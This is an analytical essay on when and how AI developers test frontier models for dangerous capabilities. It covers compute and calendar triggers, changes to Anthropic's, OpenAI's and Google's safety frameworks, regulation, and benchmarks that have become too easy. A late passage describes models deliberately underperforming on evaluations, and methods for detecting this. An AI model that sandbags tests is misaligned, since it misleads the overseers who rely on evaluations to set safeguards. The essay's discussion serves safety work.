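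An event trigger avoids the wait, but somebody has to recognise the event. OpenAI's 2023 framework included an imagined case in which its safety team finds a much more effective way of prompting models. The team updates its forecasts, expects a model still in training to reach the "critical" level of cyber risk within six months, and asks for an urgent decision. OpenAI would then stop developing the model until it had adequate safeguards. The case is encouraging partly because OpenAI's own staff make the discovery, whereas after a release a customer or an attacker may make it.

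In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz saw a more general danger in learning from one release to the next. People may fail to anticipate discontinuous changes, which are exactly the most dangerous situations. Frequent tests reduce this danger, but only for abilities that someone has thought to test.

Calendar triggers also become looser when progress speeds up. To explain what it would mean for the pace of AI progress to double, Anthropic uses an example in which effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, and 81-fold at the doubled pace:

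| | Ninefold a year | 81-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Time until a 2x test | 3.8 months | 1.9 months |
| Time until a 4x test | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| Time until a 6x test | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| Growth during a six-month interval | 3x | 9x |

If growth in training compute speeds up, a compute rule automatically brings the next test forward. Under a six-month rule, doubling the pace would raise the growth between tests from threefold to ninefold without breaking the rule. This is a practical concern because METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. A developer that tests at whichever trigger comes first protects itself against both faster training and discoveries that need no training.

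### What replaced the intervals

In October 2024, after a year, Anthropic extended its testing interval from three months to six but kept the fourfold rule, because the shorter interval had led teams to test often rather than thoroughly. It admitted in its public log of policy changes that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late, but thought the extra days had improved them (Anthropic, 2026).

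The company dropped the requirement for a sixfold margin at the same time, saying that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine exactly how large the margin should be. In one area of risk, it had not designed its tests to establish the margin. It judged that this posed little risk "at present, where capability improvements happen more smoothly with scale", but added that numerical predictions might become necessary later. The margin was meant to protect against abilities that rise quickly, so expecting them to rise smoothly was a weak reason to do without it.

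Anthropic had a better reason, which was that its models were still far from the danger levels. Its tests had also omitted some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In a discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of the company's stress-testing team wrote that the tests had significantly understated the models' abilities, but that the models were far enough from the danger levels for this not to matter. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* also criticises the new wording, under which the company would "routinely" check whether a full assessment was due. A plain promise to run one at least every six months would have been firmer.

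In February 2026 Anthropic completely rewrote the policy and dropped the fourfold rule. Under the July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. When it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it also analyses that model's risks separately. If it determines that a model used internally could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating AI research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

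When Anthropic (2026) announced the rewrite, it gave broader reasons and did not discuss the interval. It said that capability thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. It also argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

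*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments a company won't follow in practice. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and notes that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

OpenAI used to time its tests by doublings of effective compute and now times them by deployment. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for testing any new or updated deployment that has a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold not already covered by the company's safeguards. OpenAI explained that reasoning methods could unlock new abilities with less training than before, so it was releasing better models more often and needed tests that could keep up. Automated tests now come first, and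 experts carry out slower investigations to check that those tests can be trusted. OpenAI also treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what people will eventually get a model to do.

Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google tests a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. For later versions, it uses general benchmarks, and sometimes a lighter form of the danger tests, to check whether a round of post-training has materially changed the model's capabilities. Google has kept a safety buffer, and if progress speeds up so much that the buffer no longer seems adequate, it may test more often or lower the alert threshold. This is a sensible response to a change in the rate of progress, though the framework lets Google decide when to apply it.

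The new triggers are better suited than the compute triggers to the way developers now improve models. But "material" and "significantly more capable" are judgements, so a company may have to notice a jump before it runs the full tests that would measure it. Quick automated tests on every version reduce this problem. Requiring the full tests whenever effective compute grows by a fixed multiple would still be a useful backstop, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a jump.

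### Before internal use or before release?

A model can cause harm before customers can use it. Thieves can steal it, and employees may give it access to the company's code and let it run experiments with little supervision. A jump in its abilities would affect the developer first. Anthropic's current policy therefore covers some models used only internally, and OpenAI's 2025 framework covers important agents that the company does not release.

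SB 53 covers this period only partly. It requires a transparency report by the time of release but sets no testing interval. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also explain in their safety frameworks how they review risks when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A dangerous ability could therefore appear in an internal model just after one summary and go unreported until the next.

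Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice commit to a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market. They also commit to running lighter tests before and after that, at trigger points they define themselves. The code suggests basing these points on time, training compute, stages of development, the number of people with access, or the tools a model can use. Signatories must also update their report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The suggested triggers cover most of the ways an ability can arrive, but a developer can still set them far apart. The duties are also tied to the EU market, so they may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research.

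Both sets of rules leave companies considerable discretion over when to evaluate models. For example, OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with both, and under it the company tests covered models before deployment and may assess risks at other stages. For internal use, OpenAI applies the process only in some cases, to address the risk that a model gets around the people and systems overseeing it.

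In 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that developers spend a period testing a newly trained model before they use it to build stronger ones. This would protect against a case that neither a compute interval nor a pre-release test rules out, in which a model jumps in ability and starts helping to design its successor before it goes through its slowest tests.

A longer waiting period allows more testing but delays research more. Suppose that automated tests take two days, attempts by experts to misuse the model take three weeks, and a laboratory trial takes six months. A one-month wait would leave time for the first two but not the trial. If the developer can keep using its older models in the meantime, and the new model would make research 1.5 times as fast, the developer would lose half a month of progress by waiting a month. If the new model would make research five times as fast, it would lose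 four months of progress. Companies would have the strongest reason to cut the period short when a model had jumped the furthest, so they would need to set the length in advance, and probably agree on it with their competitors.

### Tests that have become too easy

All these schedules assume that a test can reveal a jump when one happens. A test on which models already score near 100% cannot. Suppose that scores follow the S-shaped curve used for the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a slope of 0.2, and that a new model is 10 index points better than the last:

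| Test | Old model (150) | New model (160) | Visible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old test (difficulty 130) | 98.2% | 99.8% | 1.6 points |
| Harder test (difficulty 155) | 27% | 73% | 46 points |

On the old test, most testers would dismiss the gain as noise. Running that test twice as often would not help.

This has already happened in biology. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the tests the company could run quickly, so it could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low, though passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

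Measurements of autonomous work have the same problem. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, an online discussion, says Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was too long for METR's tasks to measure accurately. METR was working on longer tasks, but models seem to have partly mastered one new set, built with Epoch AI, before it was finished. The discussion suggests that at some point it may not be worth maintaining the time horizon in its original form. Researchers are looking at cheaper substitutes, such as having AI systems judge a task's difficulty instead of timing people.

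Harder tests are expensive because researchers have to time people doing them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* works out the cost of adding 50 tasks that each take an expert 32 hours. Timing two people on every task would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million, not including the work of designing the tasks. High reliability matters for an attacker who gets only one chance, but it is also difficult to measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers would need many more tasks, and very short ones, to find the length of task that a model completes 99% of the time.

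By late 2026, the difficulty affected judgements about whole companies. In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. That argument depends on how well tests can establish those limits. Anthropic had acknowledged in February that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

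Models may also score below their actual ability on a test. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) warns that capable models may hold back on evaluations, and METR has been improving its automated monitors for catching deliberate underperformance. Models sometimes say they suspect they are being tested, though this does not show that they are underperforming on purpose. If a model did hold back during tests but not afterwards, it would appear to its developer to have suddenly gained an ability on release.

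A smooth trend can help detect deliberate underperformance. If a developer has forecast from earlier models that the next one will score about 60% on a set of cyberattack tasks, and it scores 35%, the shortfall is a reason to investigate before treating the low score as a sign of safety. The developer could fine-tune the model on similar tasks and see whether the score suddenly recovers. This works only for abilities that earlier models already had to some degree, and only if those models weren't deliberately underperforming too.

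When tests can't show whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, its developer can act as if it has. OpenAI has done this when it had no direct evidence that a model had reached a new level but could not rule it out, and Anthropic has also added safeguards in uncertain cases. This approach is practical when the safeguard is a filter on dangerous biology questions, but it is much harder to sustain when the next level requires security against the world's most capable spy agencies, which Anthropic says it may be unable to achieve alone.
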